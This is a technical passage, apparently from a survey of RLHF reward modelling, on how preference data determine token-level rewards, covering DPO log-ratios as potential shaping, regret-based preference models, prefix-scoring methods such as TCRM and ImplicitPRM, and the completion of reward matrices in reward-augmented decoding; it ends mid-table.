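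Less information would be enough for most purposes. If annotators compared unfinished responses to a prompt with each other and with finished ones, the rates at which they preferred one response to another would determine the running total of reward at every prefix, up to one shared constant. Subtracting each running total from the next would then give the reward of every token except the first. The rewards of the possible first tokens would be known only up to that constant.

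Annotators probably could not answer such questions in the way the theorem requires, because they would have to decide whether adding "the" to half a sentence is better than adding nothing, while ignoring everything that could follow. Skalse and colleagues also leave open what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length, as they would in any practical scheme.

Developers can instead get preference labels for individual tokens from a language model. *TLCR* (2024) describes a method that derives these labels from an external language model's revisions of responses. The labels add information about how the reward is divided among tokens, but this information comes from the model's edits rather than from the people who compared the complete responses.

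### How DPO splits the reward

DPO trains on complete responses, but its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues show what these per-token log-ratios mean.

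The derivation works backwards from the end of the response. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected remaining reward, minus the remaining penalty, that a language model can achieve from prefix $s$. It is zero once the response is complete. At an unfinished prefix, the best model chooses probabilities for the next token that maximise the average of $r(s,a) + V(sa)$ minus the penalty for that step. This has the same form as the objective for whole responses, so the solution does too:

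$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + V(sa) - V(s))/\beta},$$

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + V(sa))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms of the first line gives

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(sa) - V(s).$$

A token's log-ratio is therefore its reward plus the change in value it causes. This sum is a potential shaping of $r$, with the value function as the potential.

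If we start from the last-token split, the value is 2.82 at the prompt, 3.43 after A and 1 after B. The first token of AA then receives $0 + 3.43 - 2.82 = 0.61$, and the second receives $4 - 3.43 = 0.57$. If we start from the average split, the value after A is only 0.43, because this split assigns 3 of the reward to the first token. That token receives $3 + 0.43 - 2.82 = 0.61$, as before. The log-ratios are the same whichever split we start from, so we can't use them to tell which split is true.

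Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as with whole responses, every equivalence class has a member that is a log-ratio. This is weaker than their claim that DPO can represent any dense reward function, meaning one that rewards tokens throughout a response. For example, if annotators rewarded tokens as in the average split, a perfectly trained DPO model would still assign 0.61 and 0.57 to the tokens of AA instead of 3 and 1.

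The split also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model still chooses the first token evenly, but follows A with another A with probability 0.9. With the same annotator preferences as before, the second token of AA now receives 0.09 instead of 0.57. A token's log-ratio cannot exceed $\beta \ln(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, because no probability can exceed 1. So a token that the reference model already writes 90% of the time can receive at most $0.105\beta$, even if the whole answer depends on it.

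### Rewards and Q-functions

The same paper has a result that seems to contradict the ambiguity. The optimal Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of writing token $a$ after prefix $s$ and continuing in the best way:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + V(sa).$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. If two reward functions differ, we can find a token where their rewards differ but all later rewards match. The values after that token are then equal, so the Q-functions must differ at that token. To recover the reward from $Q^*$, we can calculate the values from $Q^*$ and solve the Bellman equation for $r$.

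The result doesn't help identify the rewards, because comparisons don't determine $Q^*$ either. Adding the same number to all of a language model's raw scores at a prefix leaves its next-token probabilities unchanged. In the example, $Q^*$ after a first A is 3.31 for A and 1.31 for B under the last-token split, and 0.31 and −1.69 under the average split. Both pairs give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A trained network outputs particular raw scores, but the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this free level is the potential function, so the raw scores and the rewards each have one free number per prefix.

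Skalse and colleagues draw the same distinction for a broader class of problems. When the current state and action determine the next state, the Q-function determines the reward of every possible step, whereas the action probabilities determine it only up to potential shaping.

### What if people judge regret?

The theorem on fragments assumes that people judge a fragment by the rewards inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the car about to crash has the higher summed reward.

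They propose that people judge regret, which measures how far a fragment departs from the best possible decisions. If $V_{\max}(s)$ is the highest total reward still available from prefix $s$, the regret of a token is

$$V_{\max}(s) - \big[\,r(s,a) + V_{\max}(sa)\,\big].$$

In the example, a reward of 4 is available at the prompt and after A, but only 1 is available after B. The regret is therefore 0 for a first A, 3 for a first B, and 2 for a B after A. People who judge by regret would prefer a first A to a first B 95% of the time.

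Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based comparisons of all fragments of a given length identify the reward function in a weaker sense than the one used so far. Every reward function that fits the comparisons leads to the same optimal behaviour, even when the choices contain no noise. Comparisons based on summed reward do not guarantee this in several cases. For instance, if people compare only fragments of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward of every step leaves the comparisons unchanged, but it can make an agent prolong its task or cut it short. A language model could then write responses that are too long or too short.

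The individual token rewards remain ambiguous, however. Potential shaping lowers $V_{\max}(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, and all the potentials cancel in the formula for regret, so the three splits in the table have identical regrets. If people judge regret, we can't tell the splits apart even with unlimited comparisons of fragments, and the exact recovery in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues is no longer possible.

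The total-reward and regret accounts of human judgment predict the same preferences between complete responses to the same prompt. The regret of a complete response is the best available total reward minus the response's own total, and the best total cancels when we compare two responses. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also derives an equivalence between the token form of the Bradley-Terry model and the regret model. We therefore can't tell from ordinary preference data which account is right.

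The evidence on how people judge fragments comes from simple navigation games. In one, where players deliver goods on a grid, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted online workers' choices better than summed reward did. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that the way people judge can change. Training participants to judge by either regret or summed reward moved their choices closer to that measure, and in some settings rewording the question was enough. The training did not carry over reliably to a new task, possibly because applying it there was tiring. Anyone asking people to rate fragments of text would have to choose a way of judging and teach it to them.

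Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that if a developer assumes people judge by summed reward when they really judge by regret, the learned function estimates the optimal advantage. This is regret with its sign reversed. The exact advantage is a potential shaping of the true reward, so using it as a reward preserves the optimal behaviour. It also makes planning unnecessary, because the best action at every state has the highest immediate score. Using an estimate with errors is riskier. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, treating the estimate as a reward led to different performance from choosing actions directly by estimated advantage, usually because errors had created an incentive to keep going or to stop.

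Knox and colleagues treat each complete chatbot response as one action in a conversation, and do not consider how the model chooses its tokens. RLHF normally trains the model to maximise the score of each response without counting later turns. This is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the response's effect on later turns, but if the score is a reward, this training ignores the rest of the conversation.

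### Does DPO assign credit to tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues also argue that DPO learns credit assignment, meaning that it identifies which tokens made a response good or bad. They trained Pythia 2.8B on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. One post described a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed a correct summary of it to mention an offer of 250k and a management position, then calculated the log-ratio of each token. The false details stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. Two further examples gave similar results. Later papers have repeated the claim. For example, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites these findings as evidence that reward reaches key tokens.

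The examples are consistent with the theory if a token's credit means the change it makes in the expected outcome. At the same prefix, the difference between the log-ratios of "38" and "250" is the difference between the expected outcomes after each. The total rewards, the reference model and $\beta$ determine that difference exactly, whatever the true split among tokens. The log-ratio doesn't measure how much annotators valued the token itself, and its sign doesn't show whether the token is good. The log-ratio's average at a prefix, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is never positive, and it is negative wherever training has changed the probabilities. In the example, the average after a first A is −0.43.

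The DPO split also depends on $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the split approaches the optimal advantage, which compares each token with the best available choice. As $\beta$ grows, the split approaches the average split with 2 subtracted from the first token's credit, a version that compares each token with what the reference model would write on average. All of these are reasonable definitions of credit, and choosing among them is a convention.

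This convention is well suited to search. The log-ratios of the first few tokens add up to the reward so far plus the value of the current prefix, minus a constant for the prompt. This running sum estimates how well the response is likely to turn out, and it is the same for every split. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses the sum to decide which unfinished responses to extend. Rafailov and colleagues tested a related method, beam search, which keeps several of the most probable unfinished responses at each step. Using five beams raised the win rate of their summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell.

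The choice of split matters more when a method gives tokens unequal weights. Suppose we multiply the first token's reward by 1.5 and the second's by 0.5. The gap between AA and BA, which was 3 in every split, becomes 1.5 for the last-token split, 3.5 for the average split and 3.9 for the DPO split. The potentials no longer cancel, so the gap depends on which split we chose, and the preference data didn't determine that choice.

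In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) acknowledge that the token rewards are not unique under potential shaping, and they adopt the log-ratios as a canonical split, which anyone can reproduce from the same two models. Their method multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight during DPO training. A small network sets the weight from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The log-ratio is noisier where the reference model is more uncertain. The normalising terms that cancel in ordinary DPO don't cancel here, because two responses have different prefixes once they diverge. Zhao and colleagues drop these terms and describe the resulting loss as an approximation.

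They tested the method on models with two to eight billion parameters, using about 60,000 pairs that an existing reward model had labelled. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest, were mixed:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 compare a model's responses with those of a GPT-4 model, while MT-Bench gives absolute ratings. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the MT-Bench score fell. On the smaller models, the gains over DPO were smaller, and *TGDPO* (2025), a method that guides DPO with token rewards from a separate model, did better on some measures.

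These gains suggest that log-ratios contain information useful for training. They don't show that the split is correct, because a weighting can help for other reasons, such as reducing noise. The log-ratios also kept changing, and the tokens with the largest ones early in training overlapped by only 56% with those late in training. Zhao and colleagues argue from this that the weights should be updated continually, and the fixed weights in the table did help much less. But they fixed those weights at the end of a short warm-up (4% of training by default), when the log-ratios had barely moved from zero. A fairer test would take fixed weights from a fully trained DPO model.

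They also mention earlier findings that log-ratios can give great weight to punctuation and line breaks, which they attribute to the early stages of training. Another possible cause is the way implicit reward models generalise. Razin and colleagues found that when the implicit reward of one response rises, the reward of another response with the same meaning but different tokens can stay the same or even fall. So a token's log-ratio may partly reflect the wording of the training data.

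*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO's token scores with those of a variant on an example pair and judges DPO's to be imprecise. It also reports that the variant separates chosen from rejected responses by a wider margin (0.74 against 0.54). The margin depends only on each response's total score, so it can widen or narrow without the split of that total among tokens becoming more or less accurate.

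Log-ratios may also fail when a model is trained with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and learns a small adjustment to them. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that LoRA keeps the model so close to the reference that the log-ratios become tiny. Rescaling them within a response can then give every token nearly the same weight, or put almost all the weight on a few arbitrary positions. The experiments are small, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The proposed replacement, which measures how much the adjustment changes the hidden representation at each token, performed about as well as existing methods. The argument fits the narrower gains of Se-DPO on the smaller models, which Zhao and colleagues trained with LoRA, though the models' size could also explain those narrower gains.

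Nevertheless, new methods continue to use this split. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), for example, adds a risk score for each token to DPO's log-ratios. An alternative is to collect evidence about tokens by experiment. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) describes masking parts of a model's reasoning and measuring how far the probability of the final answer falls. Parts whose masking causes a large fall receive more weight in reinforcement learning. On grade-school mathematics problems, with models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, this improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and reversing the weights consistently lowered it. Reversing weights that come from DPO's log-ratios would be a useful check on them too.

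## What do a reward model's scores mean partway through a response?

A reward model can score every prefix of a response in a single pass, but the usual training loss uses only the score at the last token. If the earlier scores measured how well the response was going, developers could stop poor responses early or find the word that lowered the score.

The loss gives no reason to expect this. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving unfinished text any scores at all. A prefix's score is the running total of its token rewards, so this is the same freedom that makes token rewards non-unique. But a trained network uses the same weights to score every position, so only experiments can show what its early scores are like.

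### Ordinary reward models at the halfway point

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the scores that ordinary reward models give at the middle token of each response. The test pairs came from a held-out tenth of Skywork, a public dataset of 80,000 preference pairs. The preferred response scored higher 48 to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. At the last token, the same models scored the preferred response higher 84 to 94% of the time. A reward model trained differently picked the preferred response from the first halves 89% of the time, so the first halves did contain useful evidence.

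Early in a response, ordinary reward models seem to rate the text so far rather than forecast how the response will turn out. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The models favoured the eventual winner 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, but they agreed more than 65% of the time with judgments of the fragments themselves, which GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 made in place of people.

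Early scores can be useful even if they predict final scores only loosely. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, had Llama 3 8B write 1,000 responses to one prompt, and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were correlated. Dropping every response whose early score was below the early score of the response that finished highest would have saved about 85% of the tokens. However, *TreeBoN* reports that scores of partial responses fluctuate widely from sentence to sentence, and that a low one can precede a very high final score. These findings are compatible, because discarding the worst of 1,000 responses takes much less precision than choosing between two good ones.

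### Training every prefix to predict the final score

Nikulkov's remedy, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains the score $r(s_t)$ at each prefix $s_t$ to equal the expected final score:

$$r(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) \mid s_t\,].$$

The average is over the ways the response might continue. In the earlier example, the two-token responses AA, AB, BA and BB had rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1. If the writer is equally likely to choose A or B for each token, the score should be 3 after A and 1 after B. The changes in score from token to token then reproduce the average split, under Nikulkov's convention that an empty response scores zero.

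TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms for each response of $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{look-ahead}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big(r(s_t) - [\,r(x,y)\,]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big(r(s_t) - [\,r(s_{t+1})\,]\big)^2 .$$

Here $s_{T+1}$ is the complete response, and square brackets mark a target that training treats as a fixed number.

The look-ahead term compares each prefix's score with the final score. Suppose the final score $Z$ varies with the continuation, and the model outputs $c$ at the prefix. The average squared error is

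$$\mathbb{E}\,[(Z-c)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Z) + (\mathbb{E}[Z]-c)^2 .$$

The choice of $c$ affects only the second part, which is zero when $c$ is the expected final score. After A, for instance, the final score is 4 or 2, so the best output is 3.

The smoothness term compares each score with the next one, so we can work out the best score at each token by starting from the end. One token before the end, the target is the final score, so the best output is the expected final score. One token earlier, the target is that expectation, and its average is again the expected final score. In the example, averaging the scores at A and B gives the prompt a score of $(3+1)/2 = 2$, which is also the average of the final scores 4, 2, 1 and 1.

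This argument requires fixed targets. If training could also move the targets, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Nikulkov also fixes the target in the look-ahead term, saying that final accuracy otherwise falls faster as the term's weight increases. But the paper's tables show higher final accuracy without the fixed target at six of the seven weights.

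Reinforcement learning has long used the same two targets to learn value functions. Monte Carlo learning compares each prediction with the final outcome, as the look-ahead term does, while temporal-difference learning compares it with the next prediction, as the smoothness term does. Temporal-difference learning can need much less data when different paths pass through the same state, because each path then helps to predict the outcomes of the others. Two responses never share a prefix again after they diverge, so both methods would give the same estimates if a separate value were stored for every prefix. Any advantage of temporal-difference learning for text must therefore come from the network treating similar prefixes alike.

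The added terms use no new judgments from annotators. The comparisons determine the final scores up to a constant for each prompt, and the responses in the dataset show how texts tend to continue. Together, the two determine the expected score at every prefix, up to the same constant.

Rashid and colleagues propose another remedy, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes of equal length and labels the preferred response's prefix as preferred. The difference between two prefixes' scores then approximates the log-odds that a response continuing the first will be preferred to one continuing the second. Reward-augmented decoding, a method for steering a language model as it generates text, also trains its reward model on prefixes.

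### Comparison with TC-λ and ImplicitPRM

Nikulkov trained TCRM on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with two earlier methods. TC-λ, from Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, was developed to classify texts before they end. ImplicitPRM, from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, scores a prefix by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens, as in DPO. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy at the middle token, then at the last token.

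| Base model | Ordinary | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 52.6 / 84.0 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 54.9 / 86.5 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 / 90.3 | 78.0 / 83.3 | 64.5 / 89.7 | 78.1 / 89.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 62.0 / 90.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 / 93.2 | 79.7 / 83.4 | 86.3 / 92.5 | 88.7 / 93.6 |
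| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | not tested | 88.9 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 71.7 / 92.3 | 84.7 / 92.5 |

TCRM improved accuracy at the halfway point on every model and left final accuracy almost unchanged. ImplicitPRM did better at the halfway point on three of the smaller models, but its final accuracy was 6 to 11 points below an ordinary reward model's.

Accuracy at the halfway point depends on the data. With Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM trained and tested on the Helpful and Harmless data reached 66% accuracy halfway through a response and 73% at the end. On UltraFeedback, it reached 76% and 82%. Some of the early signal may come from tone or formatting, and these accuracies can't distinguish that from substance.

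TC-λ trains each prediction towards a weighted mixture of the later predictions and the actual outcome. The target is only the outcome when λ is 1 and only the next prediction when λ is 0. In a test by Maystre and colleagues on medical texts, a classifier trained only at the last token was right 16.7% of the time after four tokens, compared with 16.0% for always guessing the most common category. TC-λ reached 33.7%. Training only at the end therefore generally produces meaningless early outputs, not just with preference data.

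Nikulkov set λ to 0.95 when adapting TC-λ to preference data. At that value, the final score makes up less than 1% of the target for a prefix 100 tokens from the end. In TCRM, with its usual weights, the final score makes up about 9% at every prefix. This difference could explain much of TCRM's advantage. When Nikulkov tested the two terms separately on Llama 3.1 8B, look-ahead gave 78% at the halfway point and smoothness gave 61%, while the two together gave 85%.

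ImplicitPRM rests on an identity that Yuan and colleagues prove. If $r$ is the implicit reward, the sum of the log-ratios up to prefix $s_t$ equals

$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big].$$

This value lies between the average and the maximum of the rewards that the reference model could still reach. In the two-token example with $\beta = 1$, the DPO split gives AA and AB implicit rewards of 1.18 and −0.82. The score after A is 0.61, which overestimates their average reward of 0.18.

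The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because probabilities sum to 1. It relates a prefix's score to the model's own rewards for all possible continuations, almost none of which appear in the training data. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over each complete response, so the data barely constrain the scores partway through. Rewards for every possible response would determine these scores exactly, so the problem is mainly limited data. Their alternative keeps the log-ratios but trains the running sum at each prefix, divided by the prefix's length, to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

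### What a token-by-token trace shows

One of Nikulkov's prompts is to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and one response is "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. An ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout the response. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the remaining numbers, which are correct. In a response with eleven numbers, TCRM's score drops when the list continues past the tenth number.

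If the scores were exact expectations, they would rise only when a token was better than the typical continuation. The partial recovery would then mean that the score just after the mistake had reflected the chance of further mistakes.

Another trace shows that the score is a forecast, not a judgment of the text so far. In response to a question about the capital of Italy, the model writes "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". The score falls as the extra phrase begins and partly recovers once the phrase proves accurate, though the response never contains an error. A forecast can fall simply because the writer has started something that could go wrong or that usually makes an answer worse. A poor opening can also keep a high score if writers usually recover from it.

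### Finding mistakes without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. The most direct way to train one is to label the steps, either by hand or with a program that estimates the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd samples several continuations from each step and records the fraction that reach the correct answer. That fraction estimates the expected outcome. Yuan and colleagues calculate that Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as ImplicitPRM.

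TCRM and ImplicitPRM need only a label for each complete solution. The usual test is ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions.

| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork data | Preferences | 23.7 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Whole solutions | 43.2 |
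| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematical data | Whole solutions | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |

The choice of training data mattered far more than the choice between TCRM and ImplicitPRM. The 72B model's size doesn't explain the gap, since a 7B model from the same family reached 73.5. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 0.6B, training directly on prefixes raised the score from 25.4 for ImplicitPRM to 39.1.

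Predicting the outcome is an indirect way to find mistakes, because a solver can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. *FreePRM* (2025) describes a method that labels every step correct if the final answer is correct and incorrect otherwise, with an extra category for doubtful cases. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that a solution is correct only if all its steps are, and reports an average score of 64.3 without step labels.

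*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 85.2 for a model with only four billion parameters, trained on 3,200 labelled solutions. The model writes out a check of each step before it judges the whole solution, and training rewards only the final judgment. Training with labels only for whole solutions can therefore produce a model that checks steps very well. Because there were so few examples, this ability probably comes mostly from what the model had already learned about mathematics.

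### Using one model as reward model and critic

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, needs a value function as well as a reward model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the setup in which the reward model scores complete responses and a separate network, the critic, estimates the value of each prefix. Since TCRM's prefix scores are already value estimates, one network can serve as both reward model and critic.

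Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. Using a frozen TCRM model as both reward model and critic cut peak memory by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time per training step by 19%. A separate reward model scored the resulting language model about the same as one trained with ordinary PPO. Another version, in which the critic kept learning through a small LoRA adjustment, saved as much memory but no time. Gemini 3 Pro, as judge, preferred responses from this version in 33.7% of comparisons and those from ordinary PPO in 34.3%.

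These runs are a mild test of the prefix scores because, with the settings used, training subtracts the critic's estimate from the final reward, so an error in that estimate mainly adds noise. Algorithms such as GRPO have no critic, so these savings don't apply to them.

### How far to trust a prefix score

A prefix score depends on who continues the text. In the two-token example, the expected score after A is 3 for a writer who chooses evenly, but 3.8 for one who follows A with another A 90% of the time. TCRM learns from the continuations in its training data, which may come from several writers. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so the correct prefix score changes too. Gao and colleagues therefore keep updating their prefix model on recent responses. Nikulkov's frozen model worked well, though only in the PPO runs above.

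The target is also the reward model's own final score, because nobody observes the true reward. If a reward model overrates long responses, accurate prefix scores will predict those inflated final scores.

Nikulkov also tested whether the scores are conditional expectations. Early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, but exact expectations would show this pattern too, because preferred responses are disproportionately those that turned out better than forecast. A more informative test uses the remaining error, which is the final score minus the prefix score. For an exact expectation, this error is uncorrelated with the prefix score, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation. The forecasts are therefore too close to the average, and when a prefix scores well, the final score tends to be even higher. The error shrinks as the response proceeds, but the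 score often still changes sharply at the token that marks the end, because until then the writer could add something right or wrong.

Differences between neighbouring scores need particular care because each is a small gap between two imperfect forecasts. Nikulkov suggests adding up these differences over sentences or reasoning steps to reduce the noise. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that dividing a noisy judgment of a whole response too finely can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, then makes limited adjustments for tokens within each sentence. They report that this makes training more stable.

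## Which rewards does the data show, and when can the rest be filled in?

A reward model that scores every prefix also gives a score to every token that could come next. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) arranges these scores in a reward matrix, with a row for each prefix, or context, and a column for each possible next token. The cell for context $x'$ and token $v$ holds the score of $x'$ followed by $v$.

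Training data supply a value for a cell only if some training text starts with the cell's context and continues with the cell's token. GPT-2 models, used in many of the experiments, have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a context that occurs in only one text has one observed cell and 50,256 missing ones. Filling in such a table is called matrix completion, which mathematicians studied for other purposes, such as predicting film ratings, long before anyone applied it to reward models.

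### Reward-augmented decoding

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Troshin and colleagues analyse reward-augmented decoding (RAD), a method from Deng and Raffel (2023) for steering a language model without retraining it. At each step, RAD takes the language model's most likely next tokens. A small reward model assigns a reward to the text with each candidate appended, and RAD adds $\beta$ times this reward to the candidate's logit before sampling. If $\beta$ is 10 and one candidate's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, RAD multiplies the ratio of the first candidate's probability to the second's by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$.

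RAD's reward model learns from ratings of single texts, not from comparisons. To reduce toxicity, Deng and Raffel used two million online comments, each with a human rating between 0 and 1. To control sentiment, they used millions of product and film reviews labelled positive or negative. Ratings have an absolute level, so they don't leave a free constant for each prompt as comparisons do.

Each text has one label, but the loss applies it at every prefix. For a text of $l$ tokens with label $y$, where $r_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens, the loss is

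$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \lambda_t\,(r_t - y)^2, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t}{1 + 2 + \dots + l}.$$

The weights rise towards the end of the text, where the label is easier to predict. In a four-token text, they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Several texts can share an opening and have different labels, so the loss pulls one cell towards several values. As with TCRM's squared errors, the best value $c$ is an average, here weighted by the weight $\lambda_i$ that the loss gives the cell in each text $i$:

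$$c = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

Suppose the data contain "You are kind", with toxicity 0, and "You are an idiot", with toxicity 1, and each word is one token. The cell for "are" after "You" has weight 2/6 in the first text and 2/10 in the second, so its value is $0.2/(0.333 + 0.2) \approx 0.38$. The unweighted average would be 0.5. In general, shorter texts count for more because the same opening is a larger part of them.

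An observed cell therefore estimates how toxic a text that begins this way tends to be, given how the people in the dataset continued their comments.

### What comparisons would show instead

With pairwise data, no cell has an observed value. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on comparisons to produce a reward for each possible next token. Each cell in its table holds the reward of the token itself, so a comparison constrains only the difference between two sums of cells. If two responses of 100 tokens differ from the first token on, one comparison gives noisy evidence about a combination of 200 cells, but not about any single cell. *GenARM* makes each cell the logarithm of a probability, and the probabilities in a row must sum to 1. As in DPO, this fixes the free number for each prefix by convention.

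If the cells hold prefix scores, as in RAD, a comparison involves only the two cells where the responses end. The earlier cells stay empty unless we assume something about them. One option from the previous section is to label the preferred response's prefix as preferred too. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2025) shows how this can mislead when the dataset has only a few responses that extend each prefix.

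In their example, the best response begins with prefix P and beats a response that begins with prefix Q. Two poor responses also begin with P, and both lose to that same Q response. P has then won one of three comparisons, so its fitted score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ below Q's, even though the best response begins with P.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the score should mean. If most people who start with P end up writing something poor, a low forecast for P is reasonable. Rashid and colleagues want the score to reflect the best possible continuation. In their second example, a language model continues P to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and always continues Q to a reward of 4. Q has the higher average reward, because P's average is 0, but P's best reward is higher than Q's. So someone has to choose what a cell should contain before asking whether the data determine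 it.

### The minimal rank of a partly filled table

Troshin and colleagues define the minimal rank of a partly observed table as the lowest rank of any complete table that matches all the observed cells. A low minimal rank means a few patterns can reproduce the data.

If every row has only one observed cell, rank 1 is always enough, because we can fill each row with its own observed value. Another rank-1 completion may also exist. In this example, the first table on the right repeats each value along its row, and the second repeats it down its column:

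$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? & ? \\ ? & 0.5 & ? \\ ? & ? & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\text{ or }\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reward depends only on the context in the first completion and only on the token in the second. The completions lead to opposite conclusions about the third token in the first context, yet they fit the data equally well and have the same rank.

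A square table has rank below the maximum exactly when its determinant is zero. For a 2-by-2 table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$. If a table of any size has a single gap, its determinant has the form $Ax + B$, where $x$ is the missing value and $A$ and $B$ depend on the other cells. Choosing $x = -B/A$ makes the determinant zero, so some value for the gap almost always brings the rank below the maximum. The exception is when $A$ is zero and $B$ is not. With rows $(?, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, for example, the determinant is −1 whatever we put in the gap. Troshin and colleagues show that this exception has probability zero if the cells are random numbers from a continuous distribution. Real labels are often exactly 0 or 1, so it can occur in practice.

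Troshin and colleagues show by example that a table with many gaps can still have a high minimal rank. Suppose a developer wants a model to pair certain first names with the right surnames. Each context ends in a first name, and the next token is a surname. A correct pair has reward 1, some incorrect pairs have reward 0, and the remaining pairs never occur in the data.

| Context ends in | Diaz | Evans | Fox |
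|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 |

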